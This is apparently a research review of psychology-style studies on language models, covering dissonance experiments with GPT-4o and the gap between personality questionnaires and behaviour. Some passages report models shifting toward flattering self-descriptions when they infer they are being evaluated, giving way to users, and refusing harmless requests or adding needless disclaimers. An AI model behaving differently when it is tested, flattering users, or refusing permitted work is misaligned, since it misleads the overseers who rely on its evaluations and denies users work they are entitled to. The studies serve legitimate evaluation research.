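A model's context window is the text it can use to predict the next token, including the conversation so far. Lehr and colleagues had argued that carry-over from this text could explain the results of their first study but not their second, because carry-over shouldn't depend on whether the model was offered a choice. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues reply that this distinction is false, since everything a model does in a conversation depends on the text in its context window, including the sentence offering a choice. They argue that because wording so easily sways a model's answers, a response to this sentence isn't evidence of anything like a self.

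Cummins and colleagues also repeated the first study three times with a new condition, in which the user supplied the essay. They ran it in the chat interface, then through OpenAI's programming interface, and then as a single block of text with labels showing who had written each part. The ratings moved in the direction of the essay every time, whether or not GPT-4o had written it.

This shows that a model's ratings can shift even when it has done nothing it would need to justify. Authorship may still make a difference, since the shift could be larger for essays the model wrote itself. These experiments also didn't vary choice, so they don't test the most interesting result of *Kernels of Selfhood*.

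The prompts in that study give a better reason for doubt. The version with a choice politely mentions both kinds of essay and explains why one would be more useful. The version without a choice includes the phrases "you must" and "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin". The two versions differ in tone and in the reason they give, as well as in choice. A demand for praise of Putin might itself make a model less likely to repeat that praise later.

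In their published answer, Lehr and colleagues present new data, which they say invalidate the evidence from the experiments with supplied essays.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

At least three explanations could account for the effect of choice. The first is context carry-over, in which the essay and the wording of the prompt push the ratings one way without the model tracking who chose what. The second is imitation. The researchers took the offer of a choice from standard dissonance experiments, which textbooks have described for decades, so GPT-4o may have matched the prompt to those descriptions and produced the published result. The third is that GPT-4o learned from many kinds of text how people stay consistent with what they have done, and applies this to the character it is writing.

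A useful experiment would vary authorship and choice together. Let G be the gap between ratings after favourable and unfavourable essays. The quantity of interest is:

D = [G(own, chosen) − G(own, ordered)] − [G(stranger's, chosen) − G(stranger's, ordered)]

*Kernels of Selfhood* measured the first bracket at 0.56. To measure the second, researchers would give the model a stranger's essay and say that the stranger had either chosen the side or been told which side to take. The second bracket might reasonably be a little above zero, because an essay by someone who chose the side is better evidence of a sincere opinion. But if it also came to 0.56, D would be zero, and GPT-4o's own "choice" would explain none of the effect. If the second bracket were close to zero, the effect would depend on the model's own apparent choice.

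A high D wouldn't rule out imitation, because a model that recognised the experiment could respond according to whose choice is supposed to matter. Other controls would help test for this. The table shows what each explanation predicts about the extra shift that comes with a choice, if the prompts match in tone and length.

| Control condition | Context carry-over | Imitation | Learned consistency |
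|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger wrote the essay | As large as for the model's own essay | Small | Small |
| The model chooses only the title, and the researcher dictates the side | Remains, because the prompt still mentions choice | Small | Small |
| The researcher deletes the essay but leaves a note of which side the model chose | Mostly disappears | Remains | Remains |
| An unfamiliar situation with the same structure | Depends on the wording | Shrinks | Remains |
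| The model's training text ends before 1957 | Depends on the wording | Disappears | Remains |

To test for dissonance in an unfamiliar situation, one that few textbooks use to describe it, a model working as an office assistant could recommend one of two suppliers, either because a manager told it to or because it had apparently chosen that supplier itself. It would later rate both suppliers based on new information.

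Researchers could test imitation more directly by training a model further on invented articles reporting that choice makes people change their opinions less. Descriptions alone can change what a model does, as with the German-speaking assistant Pangolin. If the effect of choice then reversed in the model's own ratings, descriptions of the experiment would be enough to control the effect. If the effect stayed the same, the model would probably have learned it from something more widespread than those descriptions.

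With an open model, researchers could also patch activations from the sentence offering a choice into a run where the prompt gives an order, and test whether a representation of choice changes the later ratings.

### Other models and other effects

The closest thing to a replication on another model gave a very different result. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) simulated three classic attitude-change experiments with Google's Gemma 2. In one, based on a study Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959, a character spends half an hour turning pegs on a board. An experimenter then offers the character a small payment to tell the next participant that the task was enjoyable. People who do this for little money tend to decide that the task wasn't so dull. Another simulation involved choosing between similar items, and the third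 involved expecting to have to eat a worm.

When Gemma simply played the character, it showed no attitude change in any condition of any experiment. It showed the expected changes only when the researchers made it follow a procedure based on a psychological theory. In the procedure based on Festinger's theory, the model listed the character's attitudes and beliefs, looked for contradictions between them, and decided whether any were important enough to cause discomfort. If so, it proposed three ways to resolve the conflict, picked the most plausible, and stored the result in the character's memory. Procedures based on Bem's theory and a third theory also worked.

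Gemma could therefore carry out each step of the theory when told to, but it didn't combine them unprompted. Language models show a similar gap when they can identify that a shopper is unaware of the mould but don't use this to predict what she will do. The result also counts against the idea that models learn human consistency by predicting characters, because Gemma was playing a human character and still didn't show that consistency.

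The comparison with GPT-4o is loose, however, because Gemma 2 is a different model and describing pegs as fun to a stranger puts much less text into the context window than writing a 600-word essay. Matyas and colleagues also had to adjust the simulations by hand to get stable results. In early versions, every character waited in the same café before the experiment, which conflicted with some of their personalities and caused dissonance unrelated to the pegs.

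Kundu and Goswami (2025), in *AI Through the Human Lens*, tested several commercial and open models for cognitive dissonance and found that they contradicted themselves. Self-contradiction alone does not show dissonance, which in Festinger's theory leads people to remove the contradiction. A model that leaves it in place is behaving unlike the people the theory describes.

Results on other psychological effects are also mixed, which suggests that reading about how people behave doesn't by itself make a model behave that way. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, gave seven models of that time reasoning tasks from cognitive psychology. The models made many mistakes, but often not the ones people make, and their answers to the same question varied considerably. Models also reversed the realization effect, taking more risk after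 larger realized losses, although some of their other biases are in the same direction as people's.

### Personality questionnaires and conduct

Traits are a broader test than any single effect, because psychologists expect a trait to show in both how people describe themselves and how they act. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared language models' self-descriptions with their behavior.

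The researchers first gave Big Five and self-control questionnaires to six small base models and their post-trained versions. The post-trained models described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic. Their answers also varied 40% less on the Big Five and 45% less on self-control when the researchers changed the instructions or the random sampling. In post-trained models, as in people, higher self-control went with more conscientiousness and less neuroticism, whereas the base models showed no reliable link between self-control and neuroticism.

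This looks like a developing personality, so the researchers tested whether it predicted behaviour in 12 post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one task, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, having been told that some would win points and others would lose them. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion, to test whether it would change its answer. The remaining tasks measured social bias and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

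About 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B was the only model clearly better than chance, with 82% of its links in that direction.

Han and colleagues then told the models to adopt a personality. Models told to be agreeable described themselves as much more agreeable. In one analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a run had included the instruction by about 50, but the same increase in giving way to users left those odds almost unchanged. Telling models to have strong self-control raised their reported self-control but had no detectable effect on how they played the card game.

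The result is weaker than one might expect if an assigned character guided everything a model does, but the test was hard to pass. Even in people, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour is rarely above about 0.20, and an agreeable person can hold firm on a moral question. The analysis also compared runs of the same model that differed only in things like random sampling, so they may not have differed enough in personality for any questionnaire to predict their behaviour.

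### Asking about the behaviour itself

In a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, much of the same team (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) addressed the problem of broad traits by replacing general statements with questions about the task at hand. For example, they asked whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, where a Big Five item might ask whether it is cautious. In people, stated intentions of this kind correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

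Across 11 models, the specific questions predicted behaviour much better when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation. Their correlation with behaviour was 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for giving way to users and 0.22 for the card game. The best Big Five traits had correlations of only 0.06 or 0.07 on the same tasks. The average correlation varied widely between models, from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to do the opposite of what it had stated.

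A shared conversation raises the same difficulty as the Putin essays, because the model's input includes its earlier answers and it may simply stay consistent with them. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore also put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The link between questionnaire answers and behavior disappeared for giving way to users but remained for honesty and social bias. For bias it was negative even in a shared conversation (−0.59), so models whose answers expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them. The researchers had expected this, because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show it more, but it isn't clear that the same explanation applies to language models.

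They also checked whether each behaviour was stable from one conversation to the next. Social bias was almost perfectly stable and honesty was partly stable, but sycophancy, or giving way to users, was not stable at all. A questionnaire can't predict a behaviour that the model doesn't repeat, so the failure of self-reports to predict sycophancy may mean that there was no lasting disposition to report. Assigning a personality made the questionnaire answers more consistent across conversations but didn't make behaviour match those answers.

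Another possible explanation is that questionnaires written for people cover the wrong things. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits that language models have, such as refusing harmless requests and adding needless disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers fell into five stable traits: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to everyday prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies on those traits.

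The correlation between models' self-descriptions and the human ratings averaged 0.09. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be due to chance. The result for guardedness is the most informative because people's ratings of it were the most reliable, and its correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as far more guarded. This study compared different models, so it avoids the problem of looking for personality differences between runs of the same model.

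Ratings by other language models could have hidden the gap. Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings from three AI judges but at only 0.18 with ratings from people. Contreras treats this difference as suggestive because it rests on one uncorrected test. The difference could arise because models share an idea of what a responsive assistant sounds like and use it both to describe themselves and to judge others.

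Models' advice can also differ from their questionnaire answers. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned questionnaire items about empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness and emotional control into about 2,300 realistic dilemmas. They asked 25 models what the user should do and compared the advice with the models' answers to the matching questionnaire statements. Models often agreed that people should think before acting but then recommended the impulsive option. The questionnaire statements were also about advice, so the mismatch can't be due to asking a chatbot about feelings it may not have.

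These failures don't show that models lack the concepts of agreeableness or caution. Models can predict how a person's traits go together from a few answers, and some represent those relationships internally. But to describe itself accurately, a model also needs good evidence about how it behaves, which it may lack even if it has an accurate concept of a cautious assistant.

### Answering to make a good impression

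People tend to give questionnaire answers that make them look good, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. Salecha and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models do this too. According to *The Personality Trap* (2026), the models' Big Five answers moved towards the more admirable end of each trait once they could infer that someone was evaluating them. At least part of the answer must therefore depend on the situation, since an accurate self-description shouldn't change when the model recognises a test. An assistant trained to be pleasant might still describe itself as agreeable partly because it is.

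The change resembles human behaviour, though its cause may be different. A model may have learned from text that people present themselves well when someone is judging them. It may also have learned in post-training that favourable answers earn rewards, or have seen so many completed questionnaires that it reproduces the usual flattering pattern. Comparing base and post-trained checkpoints would help separate these possibilities.

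Later work has tried to remove the effect. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) had nine models choose which of two similarly flattering statements described them better. This format greatly reduced the bias compared with ordinary agreement scales and recovered the known personality profiles about as well. But reducing the bias in a questionnaire doesn't show that the answers predict how the models behave.

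Social desirability also helps explain the single response tendency behind much of the difference between models' questionnaire scores. Plisiecki and colleagues had people rate 289 of the items and found that models at one end of this tendency agreed more readily with statements about feelings, bodily sensations and other inner experience, while those at the other end favored statements that make a person look good. GPT-5.4-Pro was at the extreme of the second group, far from the ordinary GPT-5.4, so the company that made a model doesn't determine its position.

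A standard empathy questionnaire was among those most closely tied to this tendency. A difference between two models' empathy scores may therefore reflect how willing each is to claim feelings, and be a poor indicator of how considerately each treats its users.
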